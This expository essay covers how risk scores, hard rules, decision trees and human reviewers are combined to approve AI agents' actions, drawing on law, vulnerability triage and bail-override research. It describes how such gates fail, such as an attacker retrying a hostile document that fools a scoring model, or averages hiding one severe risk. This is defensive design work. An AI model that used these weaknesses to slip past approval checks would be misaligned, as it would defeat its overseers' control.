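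An additive score makes the explanation that the Court suggested quick to work out. Say a lender requires 600 points and an applicant has 570, after losing 40 for a missed payment last year. Without the missed payment, she would have had 610 and got the loan. She can then check whether she did miss that payment. The same method works for actions. In the example score, emailing a confidential customer list outside the company scores 40. Emailing an internal list scores 30, which still requires approval, so the email would have gone out without approval only if the list had been public.

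The agency can produce such an explanation for more complicated models too, by changing one fact at a time and running the model again. It has to take more care with the results, since a change that helps one applicant may do nothing for another. If a language model makes the judgement, the agency would also have to run each version several times, because verdicts can vary between runs.

The judgment sharply distinguishes explanation from transparency. A company can still owe the applicant an explanation after publishing its entire formula, and it can explain adequately without publishing the formula. The explanation tells her how her information affected her score, but not whether a missed payment should lower it by 40 points. To contest that weight, she needs someone who can defend or change it.

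Her right to this information depends on the decision being automated, so a company might try to avoid it by having an employee sign off each result. SCHUFA makes that harder, but not impossible, because the company can still dispute how strongly the employee draws on the score. Article 86 of the AI Act applies whether or not a human made the decision. It lets a person affected by a decision based on the output of most systems listed in Annex III ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

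### A number or a name

The main argument that scores are more accountable is that their reasons are set before the case arises. An official who applies a published table can't decide that she dislikes an applicant and then look for grounds. A court can also ask precise questions, such as whether a payment was really late.

Critics reply that officials can use the score to avoid responsibility. A clerk can say that the system put the claim at 56%, her manager can say that he only entered the facts, and the people who designed the table can say that they never saw the claim. The Canadian directive partly prevents this by making an Assistant Deputy Minister responsible for the assessment. But she didn't choose the weights, because the directive has the government's Chief Information Officer develop and maintain the questionnaire. One official is therefore responsible for the inputs and another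 for the formula. If a claimant complains that the 15% deduction makes no sense, the official in charge of her programme can't change it.

This is a fault in how organisations assign responsibility, and they can correct it by naming an owner for the weights as well as for the inputs. Requiring the owner to answer objections in public and letting them change the table would also help. The harder part of the criticism is that nobody has considered the claimant as an individual. Even if the scoring is run perfectly, it will leave out the one fact in her case that has no field.

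A named reviewer can consider that fact, explain her decision under questioning and reverse it. Having her name on the decision also gives her more reason to be careful. A claimant may value this more than a flawless calculation, because she wants the benefit and a reviewer, unlike a formula, can be persuaded to grant it.

But a reviewer can produce her reasons after the decision. Someone who approved a request in ten seconds without reading it can look at it again a year later and write a sensible paragraph about why it seemed safe. She needn't be lying. She knows the facts in the file and what she decided, and can easily connect them.

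An auditor can test a reviewer's reasons much as an agency explains a score, by looking at what happens when a fact changes. If an engineer says she refused a file transfer because the recipient was outside the company, but the log shows she approved 40 similar transfers to outsiders that month, something else must have made the difference. The test needs a log of comparable cases, so it works for frequent decisions and hardly at all for a database migration that happens once in three years. For rare decisions, the best protection is to have the engineer write down the deciding facts before she knows the outcome. Her reason can still be a pretext, but she can't adapt it to the outcome.

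Naming a person also doesn't give her control. Das and colleagues describe register entries that present a system as accurate and efficient and leave the doubtful cases to officers, but rarely mention how officers are trained to recognise those cases. An officer in that position answers for mistakes she had no realistic chance of catching. Her department can then give the claimant her name, and has little reason to repair the system. The AI Act tries to prevent this by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority is the easiest of the three to check, because an auditor can count how often those people have overturned a result and find out what happened to them when they did.

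## How scores and judgement are combined

Letting an officer overturn a computed result is one way to use a formula and a person together. The main arrangements differ in how they divide the work between the two.

| Arrangement | What the formula or rule settles | What a person settles |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rules, then a score | Which actions never run, and how to treat the rest | What goes on the list of forbidden actions |
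| Decision tree | The treatment for each combination of answers | Some of the answers |
| Score that selects cases | Which actions a reviewer sees | Whether those actions go ahead |
| Separate ratings first | Nothing | A rating for each attribute, then the verdict |
| Score with override | The result, unless a reviewer departs from it | When to depart |

A company can use several of these methods at once. For example, it can set hard rules for a few actions, use a score to pick out others for review, and collect separate ratings for the rare decisions that warrant a meeting.

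### Prohibitions before points

A *hard rule* permits or forbids an action regardless of its score. In the first arrangement, a program checks the hard rules and computes a score only for actions that those rules don't settle. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that a score must not replace these checks where a constraint is non-negotiable. In their example, a policy forbids an agent from sending personal data to an outside domain without explicit approval. The score then determines only whether an otherwise permitted action needs extra approval or more logging.

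Without such a rule, the example score could allow an action that should be prohibited. Emailing a restricted file outside the company scores 10 × (3 + 2 + 0) = 50, so it goes to an approver, who may allow it. To make the system refuse the email, a designer could count restricted data as 4 instead of 3, which raises the score to 60. But the system would then also refuse to let an agent give a colleague access to a single restricted file, which previously scored 50 and needed approval. A later change to the numbers could also remove the prohibition. And if the score gave credit for safeguards, as Canada's does, a team could add enough of them to avoid the refusal.

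Attackers are another reason to prefer hard rules. Surapani and colleagues point out that a defence with a failure rate of a few percent is inadequate for irreversible actions, because an attacker can retry. Suppose a model supplies one of the score's inputs, and a hostile document fools it 2% of the time. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A rule that uses only the file's label and the recipient's address gives the same result every time, though it still depends on the label being right.

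TechTarget's *How governance as code controls AI agent risk* describes how companies enforce such rules. Engineers write them in a machine-readable language, and a policy engine checks each request when the agent calls a tool. The engine can log every decision and route high-impact actions to a person, but people still have to decide what counts as high-impact.

As Schauer described, any hard rule will sometimes fit its purpose badly. For example, a regulator may be entitled to a restricted file. The example from Surapani and colleagues allows for this by requiring someone's explicit approval for the transfer, however low the risk score. This seems better for most hard rules than outright refusal, which can be kept for actions that the company can't imagine approving, such as deleting its own audit log.

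Rules about single actions also miss harmful combinations. Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of security mechanisms and found that, at best, they only partly limit what an agent can accumulate through individually permitted steps.

### A tree in place of a sum

Decision trees of the kind that Spring, Householder and colleagues proposed for ranking software flaws are now in official use. CISA (2022), the US cybersecurity agency, published a guide to its own version, called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization or SSVC. An analyst answers five questions about a flaw:

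- Has anyone exploited it? (No evidence, a public proof of concept, or active attacks.)
- Can attackers reliably automate an attack?
- Does it give them partial or total control of the affected software?
- How much do essential functions depend on that software?
- How badly could an attack hurt people?

The tree combines the last two answers into one value (low, medium or high) by taking the worse of the two. That leaves 36 combinations (3 × 2 × 2 × 3), and the guide assigns each to one of four outcomes. *Track* means fixing the flaw with ordinary updates, and *Track\** means the same with closer monitoring. *Attend* means fixing it sooner, with attention from supervisors, and *Act* means fixing it as soon as possible, with the organisation's leaders involved.

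The flaw that had the same CVSS base score in a hospital's infusion pump and a café's menu display has a different combined value in each, assuming that attackers can automate the attack and that it gives them total control. The value is low for the display, which supports nothing essential and can hardly hurt anyone. It is high for the pump because an attack could kill several patients.

| Evidence of exploitation | Café menu display | Hospital infusion pump |
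|---|---|---|
| None | Track | Attend |
| Public proof of concept | Track | Attend |
| Active attacks | Attend | Act |

The tree separates the two devices and raises the priority of both when attacks begin. It can also change which attribute counts for more, which a sum of fixed points can't do, whatever the thresholds. Suppose attackers can automate one flaw but gain only partial control from it, while another gives them total control but they can't automate it. With no evidence of exploitation and a high combined value, the first is Attend and the second is only Track\*, so automation counts for more. With a public proof of concept and a medium value, the first is Track and the second is Track\*, so total control counts for more.

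CISA's guide doesn't explain this reversal, which could be deliberate or an oversight. Anyone who reads the table can find it and object to those four rows without changing the other 32, which is the tree's main advantage over a formula. But somebody has to decide every row, and each new question at least doubles the number of rows.

CISA also doesn't include "unknown" as an answer. Analysts make the most reasonable assumption based on past events, which requires reliable records of them. Assuming the worst whenever a value is unknown would be more cautious, but it would presumably put far more flaws in the top categories.

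A newer table from the same agency is simpler. On 10 June, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells federal agencies how quickly to fix flaws. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that authorises cloud services for the US government, will require matching rules by 7 December. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* describes four yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw is on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, whether the affected system is reachable from a public network, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether it gives them total control. The 16 combinations of answers lead to deadlines from the next major upgrade down to three days, in some cases with a forensic investigation.

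These questions leave less room for judgement than "how badly could an attack hurt people?", so analysts should answer them more consistently. But the table no longer includes the attributes that separated the pump from the menu display. A federal hospital and a federal canteen with the same flaw on publicly reachable devices get the same deadline. A single answer can also change the deadline by weeks. If a flaw isn't on the list but attackers can automate it and gain total control, the agency has three days to fix it on a public system and 60 on an internal one. Wrongly recording a public system as internal would therefore give attackers 57 extra days.

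CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* discourages users from changing the existing questions but encourages them to set the responses to suit their own appetite for risk. For agents, companies could similarly share written definitions of attributes such as data sensitivity or reversibility, while each company decides which combinations of attributes to allow.

### How many actions to send to a person

A system can also use a score only to choose which actions reviewers see, and leave the verdict to them. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) proposes scoring an agent's actions from 0 to 100. Under its sample thresholds, actions that score below 30 run, those from 30 to 60 get added safeguards, and those above 60 go to a human. The score is a weighted average over several dimensions of risk, each of which a language model rates from 0 to 1.

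An average can hide one severe rating among many mild ones. If one of ten equally weighted dimensions is rated 1.0 and the other nine are rated 0.1, the score is 19 and the action runs. AURA therefore also measures how unevenly the risk is spread, on a second scale from 0 to 100, and this example scores 54. Satta Chiris and Mishra recommend a targeted review of the outliers in such cases, but their sample thresholds use only the average. A company that adopted the thresholds without the second measure would miss the actions that a hard rule or a score based on the highest rating would catch.

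The threshold also determines how much reviewers have to read. In an invented example, a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, 20 of them harmful, and each review takes five minutes. The company is choosing between two thresholds.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Actions sent for review | 300 | 1,000 |
| Harmful actions among them | 16 | 19 |
| Daily review time | 25 hours | 83 hours |
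| Share of harmful actions that reviewers catch | 60% | 40% |
| Harmful actions stopped | 9.6 | 7.6 |

With the lower threshold, reviewers see three more harmful actions and 697 more harmless ones, but stop two fewer harmful actions. They would stop more than at the higher threshold only if they caught over 9.6 / 19 = 51% of the harmful actions under the heavier load. Even if they still caught 60%, they would stop 11.4, or 1.8 more, for an extra 58 hours of work. That is about 32 hours for each additional harmful action stopped, compared with 2.6 hours each at the higher threshold.

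The fall from 60% to 40% is an assumption. Approval fatigue makes some fall likely, but nobody seems to have measured how quickly a given team's catch rate drops as its load grows. A company could find out by inserting mock dangerous requests on busy and quiet days. The example also treats all harms as equal, but one of the three extra actions might empty an account. If such actions share a recognisable attribute, a hard rule can send them for review without also sending the other 697.

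At the higher threshold, 10.4 harmful actions a day still go through. The score misses four, and reviewers approve the other 6.4. Raising the reviewers' catch rate from 60% to 80% would stop 12.8 harmful actions a day, more than the lower threshold could at 60%. Improving the prompts may therefore stop more harmful actions than adding prompts. Surapani and colleagues recommend that a prompt show the operation, its target and inputs, the class of data, what the agent was authorised to do, and which sources influenced the request. They also recommend options beyond yes and no, such as approving once, narrowing the permission or editing the inputs.

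### Separate ratings before a verdict

Some decisions, such as moving the main customer database to a new supplier, are too rare and important for a five-minute review. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2019) proposes a procedure for such decisions, called the *Mediating Assessments Protocol*. Its examples are acquisitions and investments rather than software.

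The team first agrees on a handful of attributes that matter. People then rate how strongly the evidence on each attribute favours going ahead, without considering how important the attribute is. They rate each one separately so that an impressive result on one doesn't influence the other ratings. The team doesn't discuss the overall decision until all the ratings are visible, unless someone finds a fact that would settle it regardless of the ratings. For a database move, one such fact would be that nobody has ever restored the backup.

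In an interview quoted by NZ Herald, Kahneman said the purpose was "basically to delay intuition". People form an impression early, look for facts that confirm it and change it slowly. If the engineers at a planning meeting like the new supplier, they will tend to play down the weak rollback plan. If someone has already rated that plan 2 out of 10, the engineers have to take the rating into account.

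The protocol has no formula for the final step. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony advise against explicit weights, because executives reject methods that make a decision mechanical, and because criteria can interact in ways that fixed weights ignore. For example, whether a long outage is tolerable or disastrous may depend on the rollback plan. Kahneman and his colleagues don't treat all the attributes equally, and advise first evaluating those that could decide the outcome on their own.

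Evidence for the method comes from the Israeli army, where Kahneman's early assessments of officer candidates had failed. In 1956 he had interviewers score recruits separately on six traits, including punctuality and sociability. A simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than the earlier overall impressions. An intuitive rating made after the six scores was also useful, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions.

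The protocol goes further than this evidence supports. The army used the late intuition as one more input alongside the average, whereas the protocol lets people decide by intuition even if they ignore the ratings. A company that wanted to stay closer to the evidence could have each engineer add an overall rating at the end, average it with the other ratings, and require a written explanation if people at the meeting decide against the result.

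There is little evidence on the protocol itself. One unnamed venture capital firm reported that the method saved time and pointed to several investments where it had led to a distinctly better decision, but Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony say that quantitative effects will take years to assess. The firm's partners compare a founder with named founders they have already met instead of rating her on an abstract scale, and this technique would suit agent actions well. Engineers could ask whether a proposed deletion is more like removing an unused test volume or what happened to PocketOS.

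### When reviewers overrule the score

Courts have accepted risk scores partly because judges can depart from them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes rulings by the supreme courts of Indiana in 2010 and Wisconsin in 2016 that allowed scores to inform sentencing as long as the judge had discretion over how to use them. This discretion makes sense as a safeguard if judges depart from the score mainly when it is wrong, and several studies have tested whether they do.

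Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, compared the predictions of a model trained on past cases with bail decisions, in which judges release or jail defendants based on their likely behaviour before trial. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%. Stricter judges drew their additional detainees from across the whole range of predicted risk. Had they chosen by predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction in crime while jailing 48.2% as many people. The 2017 working paper by Kleinberg and colleagues adds that judges seemed to respond to noise as if it were signal. The judges never saw the model's predictions, so although the study shows that a formula could have done better, it doesn't show what judges do when they have one.

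Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who saw a risk score and a recommendation on release for each defendant, and could ignore both. The data come from one US city between October 2016 and March 2020, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. When they overrode the recommendation, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

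*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, gives the sample as 62 judges, so the successful minority is about six people. It also reports that a model trained on additional information about the cases predicted these judges' decisions more accurately, but the other judges' decisions less accurately. The successful judges may therefore have been better at picking out which of the extra facts mattered, though such a small group provides at most weak evidence of this.

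Many judges may use only a few facts. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites a 2001 study by Dhami and Ayton, in which simple decision trees using a few cues accurately reproduced British bail decisions. If a judge decides by a short list of cues, her discretion is closer to a second, unpublished formula than to an assessment of the whole case.

Overrides can also be unfair in ways that a score's designers didn't intend. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) summarises research on a Kentucky tool that was meant to reform bail. Judges ignored its lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, so racial disparities grew, and the total number of releases didn't rise. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied risk scores in Virginia felony sentencing and found that judges gave Black defendants harsher sentences than others with the same score. But strict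 use of the score would also have lengthened young people's sentences, and judges often declined to follow it, which reduced some of the tool's potential harms and some of its potential benefits.

If the only aim of sentencing was to prevent reoffending, the Virginia judges were wrong to be lenient towards high-risk young people. But they may also have been considering whether a young person deserves less punishment for the same act, which a risk score doesn't measure. Some overrides that look like errors are disagreements about the goal, and comparing the accuracy of scores and judges can't settle them.

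Hiring shows a similar pattern to bail. The economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs but let managers override its recommendations. Among managers choosing from similar applicants, those who overrode the test more often made worse hires on average. As with the judges, the mistakes they made when using their own judgement outweighed the benefit of what they knew.

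### Software is a different kind of case

These results suggest that a company shouldn't rely on overrides to correct its score. But they apply only partly to agents, because the algorithms in the bail studies were built from records of what defendants had done, and the firms' test was designed to predict performance. Most action scores have never been checked against outcomes. A reviewer who overrides an unchecked score is replacing one opinion with another, and the 90% figure doesn't show which is more likely to be right.

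A judge and an engineer reviewing an automated action also draw on different kinds of extra information. A judge who departs from a score may be relying on the defendant's manner, which is hard to interpret and easy to overrate. An engineer may have seen in the log that report.csv contains raw invoices, which is a decisive fact that anyone can check. Unlike a judge, she can also run the action on a copy of the system first or ask the user what he meant.

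Overrides are also harder to assess in software, because most of what reviewers see is harmless. In the reviewer-load example, a reviewer who released all 300 actions would be right about 95% of the time, so the company has to count the harmful actions that reviewers release. Requesters and attackers can influence what a reviewer sees, which the bail and hiring studies didn't examine.

### Who may override, and in which direction

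When a mistaken payment does far more harm than a delay, a reviewer needs much less confidence to stop an action than to release one. That favours letting any reviewer hold an action whose score would allow it to run, while restricting who can release an action held because of its score. Nobody at the approval gate should be able to waive a hard rule. If a rule is wrong, its owner can change it for everyone.

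People may override a score more often in one direction than the other. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyses a randomised trial of a pretrial risk score. Where the score and the judges disagreed, the score's recommendations tended to be harsher. The equivalent for agents would be reviewers who mostly release actions the score holds back, and wrongly releasing an action does more harm than wrongly holding one.

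But stricter overrides also need monitoring. In Kentucky, the unfairness came from judges who were stricter than the recommendation for some defendants and not for others. A reviewer who holds every request from a team she dislikes does the same thing on a smaller scale. If the company allows all stricter overrides, it has to compare her holds across teams to detect this.

Since a few judges did beat the algorithm, permission to release actions could depend on demonstrated skill instead of seniority. Testing reviewers on mock cases would avoid the problem that real harms are rare. If half the cases are dangerous, someone who guesses gets 50% right, and it takes about 40 cases to distinguish her fairly reliably from someone who gets 70% right. At five minutes per case, the test would take less than half a day. Reviewers may try harder than usual when they know they are being tested, so their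 work should still be checked after they pass.

### Whether reviewers record their reasons

*Forks Over Knives* (2020) calls the gap that discretion opens between a score and the final decision "override bias" when it is systematic, and cites a proposal by Koepke and Robinson that judges justify their departures and that agencies collect data on when and how these occur. For agent actions, a short list of reasons would be more useful than a blank box, because each reason calls for a different repair:

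- An input is wrong, for example because a payroll file has the label "internal". Someone should correct the label, since an override fixes only one action.
- A relevant fact has no field. If it comes up often, it should become an attribute or a hard rule.
- The inputs are right and complete, but the result seems wrong. The owner of the weights should hear about it.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* gives roughly the first two reasons, errors in the data and unusual facts about the case, as grounds for letting a person override a rule. The third, disagreement with a weight, is weaker grounds, because a reviewer who dislikes a weight will apply her own only to the cases she sees, while her colleagues keep using the published one. Recording a reason takes time, and hurried reviewers will pick whichever is first on the list. A company can check for this by verifying a sample of the recorded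 reasons. This is easy for the first reason, because the label is either wrong or not.

### Whether the reviewer sees the score first

A recommendation affects decisions even when it contains no new information. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) explains that judges changed their decisions even though the algorithm's predictions had stayed the same.

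Albright's results are consistent with recommendations changing how much blame a judge risks. If she releases someone who then commits a crime, she can point to the recommendation if it favoured release, but she bears the blame alone if she went against it. An approver who sees "low risk: approve" on the screen has the same protection, and she may rely less on her own judgement as a result.

Closer scrutiny doesn't solve this. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct before trial hardly changed. Blaming approvers for every mistake could similarly make them follow the score more often without reducing harm much.

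Asking the reviewer for a verdict before she sees the score gives the company two separate assessments. If they agree, the company can proceed, and if they differ, the reviewer can look again with the score. This takes longer, and it works poorly when the company uses the score to choose which cases she reviews, because she already knows that any action in her queue scored high. Mixing in some low-scoring actions would hide that. If reviewers are busy, the company can compromise by showing them the inputs, such as the data class and the recipient, but not the total or a recommended answer.

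### How overrides feed back into the formula

If a company uses reviewers' overrides to adjust a score's weights, the score will reproduce mistakes the reviewers share. If it fits the weights to recorded harm instead, it can't observe what blocked actions would have done. Kleinberg and colleagues faced the same problem with bail, where researchers can observe crimes only by defendants whom a judge released.

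Suppose agents propose 100 transfers to a new kind of recipient, and ten of them would do harm. Reviewers refuse 30, including nine of the harmful ones. Of the 70 that go ahead, one does harm, a rate of 1.4%. Anyone who looks only at completed transfers will underestimate the 10% risk of proposed transfers by a factor of seven. They may then lower the risk score so that these transfers run without review, which would let through the harmful ones that reviewers now refuse.

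The bail researchers got around this partly because the courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Lenient judges released defendants whom strict judges would have jailed, and those defendants' outcomes showed what the strict judges had prevented. A company can do the same by assigning actions randomly to reviewers who differ in strictness. Where that would be too dangerous, it can run refused actions in a disposable copy of the system and record any damage.
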